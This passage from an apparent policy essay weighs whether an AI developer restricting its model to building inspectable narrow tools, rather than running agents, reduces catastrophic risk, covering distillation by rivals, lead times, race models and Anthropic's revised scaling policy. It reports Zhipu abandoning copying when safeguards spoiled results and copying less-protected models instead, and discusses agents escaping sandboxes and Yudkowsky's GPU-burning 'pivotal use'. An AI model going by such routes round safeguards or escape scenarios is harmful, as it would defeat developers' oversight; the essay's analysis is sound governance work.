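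The numbers do not measure how much the copying models improved. Anthropic is also accusing its competitors using records that only it can examine. It says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Some of those gains were in areas such as biology and cyberattack, even when the exchanges contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. If Anthropic is right, a rival that collected only a builder model's programs might still produce a model that is better at much more than programming.

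OpenAI is also a target. On 26 October 2026, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI. The flaw let researchers move recorded reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. This finding shows what a copier could do, so it is weaker evidence of actual copying than Anthropic's records.

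Developers can make their models less useful to copy. Anthropic replaces some of the reasoning that users see with shorter summaries. To test the effect, it trained basic models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. According to ai.rud.is, the gains fell clearly in coding and cyberattack, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

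The Zhipu case matters most for a developer acting alone. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at cyberattack, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then went on collecting from an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and from another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

Anthropic says that, besides distillation, Alibaba used Claude to improve its internal systems for developing models and to advance its research on model architecture. A rival with access to a model that writes good software can use it for engineering work on its own AI projects.

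### How far behind the others are

Another developer can build an equal model without stealing or copying anything, and the first developer's security cannot prevent that. The lag between comparable models gives a rough measure of how long the first developer has before this happens.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

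The gap between leading American companies can be much smaller. AISI tests models on a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it reported the same score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the models were equally good, since the true success rates could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, a second company had a model that could finish the attack about a month after the first result. OpenAI had probably been training its model for much of the time that Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, so copying is unlikely to explain the short gap.

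According to ai.rud.is, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5. That would make the lag shorter than AISI's figures suggest, but this is an opinion unsupported by measurement.

Lead time begins before most outsiders know that a model exists, because they usually learn of it only when its developer announces it. Anthropic wrote in April that its own staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, so the company was getting some use from the model that its customers did not see. Rivals have unreleased models too. Comparing public models could therefore misjudge the lead time by months in either direction, especially if the adopter never releases its builder and its rivals release theirs immediately.

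If several Chinese developers were distilling American models in 2026, as Anthropic says, their lag of four to seven months already reflects any help they got from doing so. Without distillation they would presumably have been further behind, but none of these figures separates its effect from that of the developers' own work. GPT-5.5 is the clearer example of independent development.

Who catches up also matters. When OpenAI matches Anthropic, one more company has the ability and can decide who uses it, but when an open model catches up, everyone with suitable computers has it, including people who could never have trained such a model. The date an open model catches up is usually more important to a company that wants to protect hospitals from criminals, while the date a rival catches up is more important to one that worries about the rival's agents escaping.

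### What the restriction changes

The restriction helps most against distillation if the developer keeps the builder model to itself and releases only finished programs. Rivals then cannot question the builder or see its reasoning. Anthropic observed many attempts to copy its public models but none to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. This is consistent with withholding being effective, although it covers only the attempts Anthropic detected.

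But the restriction as defined does not require the developer to withhold anything. It would also permit a service in which customers submit a specification and receive a program. A rival could train its own model on every program it ordered. These would be unusually good training examples, because the restriction requires readable code that people have inspected, and many would come with tests and a written specification. A rival could place 10,000 orders through invented customers. To prevent this, the developer would have to vet its customers, limit how much each can order, or decide itself which tools to make.

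Inspecting the tools would not solve this problem. Suppose a customer orders a program that makes neural networks train 20 per cent faster. An inspector looking for dangerous behaviour would approve it, because it is a narrow tool with no hidden behaviour. But it would also help every rival that wants to build an agent. A developer that cares about lead time therefore has to refuse to build some tools because of who would benefit, even if the tools are sound.

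Unauthorised use, like distillation, becomes harder because there are fewer accounts to steal and fewer companies with a connection to the model. Contractors and testers still have access, but the developer can give them an interface that only returns programs, which would have limited what the Mythos Preview group could do. However, anyone testing the model's most dangerous abilities needs broader access and would be a good target for an impostor.

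The restriction could make theft of a builder model both harder and more attractive. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect partly because it keeps adding computers at different providers, some of which have weaker security than others. A developer that did not serve the public could run its builder model at one site with no connection to the internet. This is close to the isolation Rosen recommends, and a developer gives up less by isolating a model when it has no customers to serve. However, Anthropic also points out, as ai.rud.is reports, that theft becomes more attractive as developers close the other ways of getting at a model, and the restriction would close several of them at once. Isolation could more than make up for this, but the restriction does not require developers to isolate their models.

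The restriction does nothing to stop other developers from training their own models. OpenAI did not need Anthropic's permission to train GPT-5.5, and more developers will be able to do the same as training costs fall.

### Whether perfect security would only delay the spread

Suppose that a developer could make theft and distillation of its model impossible. The benefit depends on how soon each outsider could have obtained an equal model in some other way. For any one outsider, let *s* be the number of months until it could steal the weights, *d* the number until it could distil a good enough copy, and *b* the number until it could build or download an equal. The developer's lead over that outsider is the smallest of the three:

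lead = min(*s*, *d*, *b*)

Perfect security prevents theft (*s*) and distillation (*d*), but not independent development (*b*). A foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the weights after two months, get a distilled copy after six, or obtain an equal model from its own country's companies after nine. Perfect security would then increase the lead from two months to nine. It adds nothing against a rival company that will have its own equal model after one month.

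With these invented figures, the rival company always gets the ability first, so the lead time over unrestrained actors is one month with or without perfect security. But with perfect security, there is one unrestrained actor in the meantime instead of two. The claim that security would "only delay" the spread leaves out that it affects how many actors have the ability, as well as when the first one gets it.

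The claim is also too pessimistic about people who could never build a model themselves. A criminal gang could not train one, so perfect security would keep the ability from it indefinitely if nobody published an equal model and nobody else leaked one. But in 2026 open models arrive about four months behind, and if that continues, *b* is about four for the gang too. The claim is therefore roughly right today, mainly because other developers publish their weights.

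A single developer has limited power to lengthen *b*. It can refuse to sell the tools that help rivals train models, and it can protect its own model from distillation, but Zhipu found other models to copy. If every leading developer had protected its models equally well, the open models might have been further behind than the four months Epoch AI estimated. Nobody knows how much further, because the copying was already under way when Epoch AI made its estimate.

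A delay helps only people who can act before it ends. Each new builder model brings its own delay, and unused time from the previous delay does not carry over. If the delay is four months, a web browser that updates itself within days can make full use of it, but a hospital network that needs eighteen months would be exposed for the other fourteen.

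## Whether narrow tools can replace agents well enough that others choose them

A short lead time would matter less if the developers who caught up had little reason to run their models as agents. Whether they do depends on premise 3, that the tools are useful enough to keep customers from going back to agents. If tools do nearly everything that agents do, a developer loses little by offering only tools, and others may follow without a treaty. If tools are much worse, each developer gains by breaking the restriction, and somebody has to enforce it.

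The gap between tools and agents also determines how hard the stopping will be. Let *A* be what a customer gains from an agent in a year and *T* what the same customer gains from a narrow tool. Let *R* be the losses the customer expects from mistakes that the agent would make and the tool would not. The customer chooses the tool if

*T* > *A* − *R*.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices is worth £100,000 a year and causes £15,000 of losses. The company would choose a tool worth £90,000 without any law. If the best tool is worth only £60,000, a government would have to make the agent £25,000 a year more expensive before the company gave it up, through fines, taxes or compulsory insurance. *R* covers only losses the company bears itself, so a risk to strangers does not affect its choice.

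Even where customers choose narrow tools over agents, a rival developer does not have to adopt the restriction, because its unrestricted model can write the same tools. Its customers would use fewer agents for invoices, but the developer could keep selling agents for everything else.

### Drexler's case for services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that society can do without general agents. Drexler observes that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Society instead needs a general capacity to develop new services. AI can increasingly automate that research and development, and the systems that do it can stay separate from the services they produce. Once people can order any service they want, a general agent that improves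 itself and pursues its own goals adds nothing they lacked. Drexler concludes that such agents offer "no compelling value".

In one of the report's examples, a single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler would instead divide the work among systems that model cells, run experiments, review proposals and allocate money, with people overseeing the parts where the law already requires it. People would also make the large decisions. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer a list of excellent options for a person to choose from.

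Part of this argument is true by definition, because Drexler intends "comprehensive" services to cover as much as "general" intelligence does, including the service of coordinating other services. An agent therefore cannot do anything that the services cannot, but it may do the same work more cheaply or with less human effort. Someone who wants to make money with as little supervision as possible benefits from an agent even if every task is available as a service, because the agent also decides which tasks to do.

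Drexler's services are also much broader than narrow tools. They include agents with bounded tasks and neural networks that nobody can read, so a rival could agree with the whole report and still break the restriction. A defender of the restriction has to show that readable programs can replace agents, which is harder than showing that Drexler's services can.

One of the report's expectations has held up poorly. Drexler asked why anyone would find a compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system for radically different tasks. LLMs, including the builder model, have since turned out to be such systems, with one set of weights that can converse, translate and program. Developers do combine them with specialised software, but the general model came first and still performs much of the task itself.

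Drexler acknowledges in the report that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that people will probably build them unless somebody actively prevents it. He hopes that by the time they do, the services will be good enough to help keep the agents under control.

### Whether cheap AI labour could bring back hand-written programs

The main historical reason to doubt readable programs is the *bitter lesson*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this term in a 2019 essay to argue that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge people build in by hand. Early AI researchers wrote rules for vision, speech and games, but systems that learned from data or practice later outperformed those rules.

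In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after AGI. He read it as a claim about labour, that hand-built systems lose because the supply of human researchers grows slowly while computing power grows exponentially. Once AI systems can do the research, he suggested, the number of researchers will grow as fast as the number of computers. It might then make sense to have millions of AI researchers write old-fashioned programs by hand.

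Sutton was unconvinced. He asked what the hand-built programs would be for if AGI already existed, and said AI researchers who were not superhuman could not pass on superhuman knowledge. Patel answered that superhuman ability comes in degrees. AlphaGo could beat any human Go player, and its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero had improved by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. But when Patel pressed the point, Sutton called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

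Segerie and Gédéon had made a similar argument in *Constructability*. They quote a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of human work. They estimate that IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, took about 100 person-years to build, so the forecast labour would be enough to build 18,000 Watsons.

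The argument removes the labour shortage but not the cost of computing. A computer that runs an AI programmer could be training a neural network instead. Hand-written programs become competitive only if an hour of computing improves the result more when used for programming than for training. AlphaZero's results suggest that it doesn't in Go. AI researchers could also invent better ways to train networks, and hand-written programs would then have to perform better to compete.

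However, readable programs may not have to be the best available for people to choose them. Patel's follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, points out that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games. AlphaZero is stronger, but someone who just wants a strong opponent for Go practice loses nothing by using AlphaGo. A professional whose rival trains with AlphaZero might want to use AlphaZero too.

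### Palm trees, flowers and chess

More labour will not help if a task has no readable program at all, and seeing may be such a task. A computer receives a photograph from a 4K camera as nearly 25 million numbers, three for each of about 8.3 million pixels. Suppose a program has to count the palm trees in it. A rule that looks for a thin brown trunk under a green star will miss a tree photographed from above and count a green parasol. Programmers can add rules for parasols and for palm trees on billboards, but they will still be adding rules years later, and a million such rules might be no easier to inspect than a million neural network weights.

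Plain code does well when a short rule exists, especially if there is too little data to train a network. For example, a few lines of Newtonian physics will probably predict where Mars will be next year better than a network trained on ten thousand past positions.

Mixed programs, in which readable code connects small learned parts, fall between these cases. Segerie and Gédéon accept that some tasks may be too hard to do in plain code and would use small networks for those. They think the main uncertainty is how much good performance depends on one large, densely connected network instead of parts that people can review separately.

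They tested this with a prototype for recognising flowers. They divided the task into finding a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and divided the flower head into petals and a central disk. They trained a tiny network for each part. The flower-head detector was about 85 per cent accurate, and the leaf and stem detectors about 90 per cent. The whole system correctly sorted 76 per cent of pictures into flower and non-flower, compared with 92 per cent for an ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters. Half the pictures were flowers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

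The readable arrangement made three times as many mistakes, and it was no smaller, since the leaf and stem detectors had 960 parameters each. But unlike with an ordinary network, Segerie and Gédéon could see that the disk detector had failed on a particular picture, and they could replace the petal detector with another one without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They had to sort the image segments by hand because the AI models of 2024 were too unreliable. One flower test with very small networks is little evidence of what a current builder model could achieve, but it does show that dividing a task into reviewable parts can reduce accuracy and add work.

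Segerie and Gédéon's most encouraging example is chess. By their count, the chess engine Stockfish rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo between versions 1 and 10 while its code stayed at roughly 14,000 lines. A player 780 Elo points ahead can expect to score about 99 per cent against the weaker one. A program can therefore improve greatly without becoming longer, which helps anyone who has to read it.

But the count stops at version 10. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, and its developers later removed their hand-written method. The search through possible moves is still ordinary code, so the strongest Stockfish is a mixed program. Even in a game with exact rules, the network judged positions better than code that experts had spent years writing. Patel could reply that those experts were human and few, but nobody has shown that a million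 AI programmers would do better.

### Programs against models in games

Readable programs did better in recent experiments with games than they did with the flowers. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), an LLM translated the rules of each game into Python, and an ordinary search program used the code to look ahead and choose moves. The study tested ten games, four of them invented for it. In nine of the ten, this method matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Half the games hid some information from the players, so the method isn't limited to games like chess.

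In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the whole strategy as a program. It rewrote each program about 89 times on average, using the results of play. On 16 one-player text games, with rewards from 0 to 1, the finished programs averaged 0.870, while the same model averaged 0.673 when it played directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, averaged 0.844, although it scored higher than the programs in five games and lower in three. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

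The difference in running costs was much larger. Lou and colleagues spent about $640 on 240 matches with GPT-5.2 in two settings, roughly $2.70 a match, while the programs cost almost nothing to run. The customer also has to pay for writing a program, but only once. A company that repeats a task a million times a year has a good reason to choose a tool even if it trusts agents completely.

These games suit programs unusually well. Lou and colleagues left out nine games played through free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to identify liars. They also did not try to write programs that play whole two-player games, because such a program has to reason about what its opponent will do.

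*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested programs written by an LLM, using 170 tasks from 34 video games that kept running while the player worked out what to do. Players saw only the screen. The LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, revised its programs between attempts, with up to eight attempts of one minute each. On average, the programs got 47.8 per cent of the way to their goals, compared with 30.9 per cent for a neural network trained to play directly.

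That comparison favours the programs, because the model that wrote them was much larger than the one that played directly, and because they were scored only on their best attempt in each run. When the large model both wrote programs and played directly on 31 mostly demanding tasks, its programs averaged 32.3 per cent and its direct play 26.5. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −1.6 to 13.2 points, so the programs may have had no real advantage, even though they were still scored on their best attempt.

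Qiu and colleagues found a clearer difference in speed. The large model typically took about four seconds to reply during play, while a program for the number puzzle 2048 took about five thousandths of a second. In a simulated block-stacking game, specially trained networks averaged at most four of the 30 layers. A program written by a person who knew the simulator's graphics finished the tower in 14 of 16 games.

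So programs can sometimes process images well enough to act on them, at least in video games, where an apple looks much the same every time. The programs Qwen wrote could also call ready-made visual services. If those services are neural networks, as image-recognition services usually are, an inspector could read the program's strategy but not all of the process that identifies what is on the screen.

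Builder models may not always write their tools as code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked models to write strategies for three miniature Atari games in a single reply, either as Python programs or as the roughly 20,000 weights of a small neural network. Models could write working code before they could write working weights, though each model wrote code only once per game. The paper also reports that leading models can now turn programs into weights. If models become better at writing networks than programs, their most useful tools will be ones that inspectors can't read.

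None of these experiments compares a program with the best agent a customer could have. An agent can write the same program, run it, and step in when it fails. Under the restriction, customers would lose the benefit of the agent stepping in, so they would lose nothing on tasks where the program never fails. This is one way to put Gwern's argument that agents will outperform tools. Lou and Qiu's programs also improved because models could see how the programs had performed. A strict reading of the restriction would slow this feedback, as it would have in the Bun port, and fewer rounds of revision would probably make the tools worse.

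### Tax, medicine and negotiation

Tax calculation is close to the ideal case. Suppose a country taxes income above £12,000 at 20 per cent. Someone who earns £42,000 owes 0.2 × (42,000 − 12,000), or £6,000. Programmers can write this rule in code almost as the law words it, and an inspector can compare the two line by line. A more intelligent system could not give a better answer, because £6,000 is already correct.

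A narrow tool would be less convenient than an agent. A photographer who buys a camera drone and also flies it on holiday has to decide how much of its price is a business expense. An agent could search her calendar and emails, estimate 70 per cent and file the return. With a tool, she would have to enter the figure herself. The tool could still import her bank statements and send the return once she approved it, since an inspector can check the code for both tasks. Using it might take her an extra evening a year, and she might get less help with unusual cases. If she also worries that an agent might file something foolish in her name, she may prefer the tool even if no law requires it.

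**Medical advice** depends much more on understanding the patient. The rules in Skalse's expert system take symptoms and test results as input, but a patient might say "my chest feels tight on the stairs, mostly after coffee", and the system has to translate this into symptoms that the rules recognise. Plain code would need a form with boxes to tick, and the patient might tick the wrong one. A small learned component could interpret the sentence instead.

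Such a mixed program keeps part of its guarantee. It can only recommend treatments on its list, so it never recommends homeopathy, however wrong the learned part is about the patient. But it could recommend an antacid to someone with heart disease, and inspecting the rules would not reveal that risk. Unlike an agent, the tool cannot follow up an odd remark that no rule mentions or notice a week later that the patient never had the blood test, and it needs a learned part to interpret a scan.

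Whether hospitals would accept those losses depends on how large the losses are. A doctor can supply some of what is missing, and a hospital that may have to defend a decision in court has reason to value rules it can read. But if agents made a third as many mistakes as the tool, as the ordinary network did with the flowers, hospitals would find it hard to justify the tool to patients. The restriction would then lead to deaths among the adopter's customers, and people with good motives would press to relax it.

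**Negotiation against an adversary** is the worst of the three for tools. Suppose a manufacturer buys steel with a program that first offers £80 a tonne and adds £2 each time the supplier refuses, up to £100. The supplier uses an agent. After a few deals the agent works out the pattern, refuses ten times and gets £100 for steel it would have sold at £85. On 10,000 tonnes a year, the manufacturer overpays by £150,000.

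A better program would vary its offers and sometimes walk away. But the supplier's agent could still try something the program has no rule for, such as offering a lower price for late delivery or inventing a rival buyer. Search programs like those of Lehrach and colleagues cope with opponents and hidden cards because the rules of a game limit what an opponent can do, while in a negotiation the other side can bring up anything.

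Drexler would have the tool suggest offers and a person choose among them. That should work for a contract that takes weeks to settle, and the person can recognise as well as anyone when the other side has invented a rival. It won't work for a company that makes thousands of small deals a day. Drexler acknowledges that in fast contests such as financial trading and missile guidance, competition favours handing control to AI. Speed alone is no reason to choose an agent, since a finished program reacts faster than an LLM. The tool loses to an agent when the other side does something new and there is no time to ask a person or order a revised program.

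The supplier gains what the manufacturer loses, so the value of the manufacturer's tool depends on what the supplier uses. The tool might be adequate if the supplier also used one. But if the supplier uses an agent, and an agent would have got the manufacturer the £85 price, it would take a penalty of about £150,000 a year to keep the manufacturer from switching.

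## Whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk

When a manufacturer leaves a developer that restricts its AI to building software for a rival that offers AI agents, the first developer becomes safer and the rival a little more dangerous. Everyone else is better off only if the first change is larger.

The earlier calculation treated everyone except the adopter as one group. With several developers whose risks are independent, the total risk is 1 minus the product of their chances of not causing a catastrophe.

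The figures in the table are illustrative. If the leader poses a 15 per cent risk and four rivals pose 2 per cent each, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.98⁴, or 21.6 per cent.

| | Leader | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 15% | 2% each | 21.6% |
| The leader adopts the restriction and its rivals don't change | 1% | 2% each | 8.7% |
| All four rivals take up its business | 1% | 5% each | 19.4% |
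| One rival takes its place | 1% | 15% for one, 2% for the other three | 20.8% |

If the rivals go on as before, the restriction removes more than half the total risk. If they all expand to fill the gap the leader has left, most of that reduction disappears, and all of it is gone once each rival's risk reaches about 5.7 per cent. In the last row, only one rival changes, but it takes over the leader's position and 15 per cent risk, so the total is nearly as high as before. If that rival is less careful than the old leader and its risk exceeds about 15.9 per cent, the restriction increases the total risk.

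The leader in this example starts with most of the risk. Five developers with a risk of 4.75 per cent each would also give a total of 21.6 per cent, but if one of them cut its risk to 1 per cent, the total would fall only to 18.5 per cent. The total would return to 21.6 per cent if the risk from each of the other four rose by less than one percentage point. An even split is probably closer to the situation in 2026, when the leading American companies were sometimes only a month apart.

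The benefit of one developer's restraint also depends on whether the developers' systems would fail independently. If all five equal developers used the same flawed training method, and it would make all their systems fail together, one developer's restraint would not lower the total risk, because the other four systems would still fail.

### A model of the race

The rivals' responses in the table are assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the responses from what each competitor wants.

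In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters much more than skipping precautions.

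Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

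*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. If µ is larger than that, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent. With five teams it would be 80 per cent.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own ability and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

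| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Enmity always adds to the danger in this model, and extra teams usually do. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and µ is large. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win. Knowledge can also add to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. A developer that announces how capable its builder model is might therefore make its rivals less careful, even if it never sells the model.

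All the teams in the paper follow the same rule, so none is committed to holding back whatever the others do. But we can add such a team without changing the other assumptions. Suppose again that µ = 1, *e* = 1 and nobody knows anyone's ability, but one of two teams commits to complete safety and the other believes it. The other team can then be careful and still probably win. Its best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

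With five teams, the same commitment barely helps. The other four still compete with one another, so they raise their safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent. A team that commits first can therefore greatly reduce the pressure on a single rival, but not on several.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a developer down, which isn't true of every narrow tool. A developer whose tools are cheaper than a large model and just as good, as in Lou and colleagues' games, can be careful without falling behind, but one that sells negotiation software probably can't. The model also ends when one team wins, so it leaves out the risk from the other teams, which in reality can finish their own systems a few months later.

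### Yudkowsky's objection

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mostly about why aligning a very capable AI is hard, but it also discusses the developers who arrive later. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, because suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He thinks that even restraint by every powerful actor would only delay the danger, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

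A developer can build a system that is safe because it is weak, but that doesn't stop other developers from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first developers must use their AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, which he calls a "pivotal use". His example, which he describes as a mild exaggeration of what is necessary, is to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. A system that could do this would not be weak, so it would have to be made safe in some other way. He says nobody has found a pivotal use that a system weak enough to be safe could carry out, and he believes there isn't one.

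He attacks a slightly different proposal, because here the builder model is strong and only its products are limited. But a version of the dilemma still applies. If the tools are modest, rival developers can still do as they like. If a tool could stop every rival, inspectors would have to approve a program with enormous effects, written by a model that may understand those effects much better than they do.

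This argument seems right against the claim that one developer's restraint will prevent all catastrophes. Whether it also works against the claim that restraint lowers the total risk depends on how dangerous the rivals are. Yudkowsky thinks that with current methods, a sufficiently powerful AI would almost certainly kill everyone. If each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and one cuts its chance to 1 per cent, the total risk falls from 99.999 per cent to 99.990 per cent, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the rivals are at 2 per cent, the same decision by the leader can remove most of the danger. Someone who accepts all of Yudkowsky's reasoning about later developers can still favour going first if they think the rivals are much less likely to cause a catastrophe than he does.

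He also assumes that other developers will not change their behaviour unless somebody stops them by force. Protective tools could make their mistakes less harmful even if nobody stops them, and a developer that restricts its AI first might persuade some of them to do the same.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic tried something like going first in September 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was softer, saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures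 fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that society's concern is the total risk, which depends on many developers. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

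This is the last row of the first table, where one rival takes the leader's place. The pause makes things worse only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one, and Anthropic is judging that by comparing its own carefulness with its competitors'. It may well be right, but any leading developer can say it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all believe it, none will hold back.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. (The working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.) In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control. It promises no delay when a close competitor has poor safeguards.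 Because its rivals are so close, Anthropic will probably be in this last situation most of the time.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave his own reasons on the day of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says he never thought it was a good idea for responsible developers to slow down alone. He also acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the old policy was a binding promise, although the company had always kept the right to revise it.

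He argues that a pause would not work as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people to make biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that stopped work while the evidence was this unclear would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. Some companies not far behind, which he doesn't name, would see the pause as an opportunity.

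Karnofsky says the situation is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. That doesn't quite follow, because the chance to get ahead while the other side cooperates is what tempts people in a prisoner's dilemma. His conclusion requires the stronger claim that these companies would refuse even a pause that everyone else joined.

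His most useful argument is about the pressure the pledge created inside Anthropic. Staff knew that if they declared a model to have crossed a higher threshold, the company might have to stop work at great cost and with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgement. The restriction would create similar pressure over the word "tool". A company losing customers to agents would have a strong incentive to decide that a program that consults the builder model forty times a day still counts as a tool.

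His other objections apply less well, because a developer that adopts the restriction can still train builder models, keep its safety researchers and sell tools. But it could fall behind if it had to give up agents in its own research. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A developer with a four-month lead that worked at half its rivals' speed would lose that lead in eight months. This estimate is pessimistic, since AI that only writes programs would preserve some of the speedup.

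### What critics of the change expect from going first

In his post, Karnofsky also answers the objections he expected. By dropping the pledge first, Anthropic might encourage others to lower their own standards, or show that it would be the first to break a joint pause. Regulators might conclude that the companies didn't mean what they said about safety. He replies that no leading company would pause for long because of such a policy, so it is better to admit this early, and that regulators would be right to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. This is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty. It is less convincing as a prediction of what companies would do, because Karnofsky spent a year trying to remove his own company's commitment to pause.

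The argument that other developers will follow a working example is easier to check, because Anthropic's first policy was one and the practice did spread. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new version that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later turned parts of this voluntary practice into law by requiring developers to publish their own frameworks.

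However, the laws adopted only the less demanding part of the policy. They require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but Karnofsky says no legislature has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thinks policymakers much prefer to require what developers already do, as long as it doesn't slow the industry. A developer that follows the restriction and still makes money would therefore help the case for a law, because legislators could cite it as a company that survived the restriction. If the company were losing customers, opponents of the law would cite it instead.

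Law is also slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and California did not pass its transparency law, SB 53, until September 2025. If a developer's example takes two or three years to become law, it will be too late for a builder model with a four-month lead time, though it could still be in time for a later one.

Going first might also change minds more quickly. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its effort into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask the other companies to join. As evidence, the post cites Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, who called for a German AI safety institute in response to Anthropic withholding Mythos from the public.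 The post predicts that a pause would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too".

One commenter thought that Anthropic could pause only once, with very little chance of setting off a global pause. Another argued that withholding Mythos worked because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and that pausing over general worries, then restarting without much progress, would not send the same message. Restricting AI to building software looks better than a pause on this point, because a developer could point to a particular danger, agents that break out of their sandboxes, and to a product it still sells.

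According to the post, rivals are unlikely to catch up much in three months. That seems optimistic, given how short the top developers' lead already is.

### The 2026 pauses

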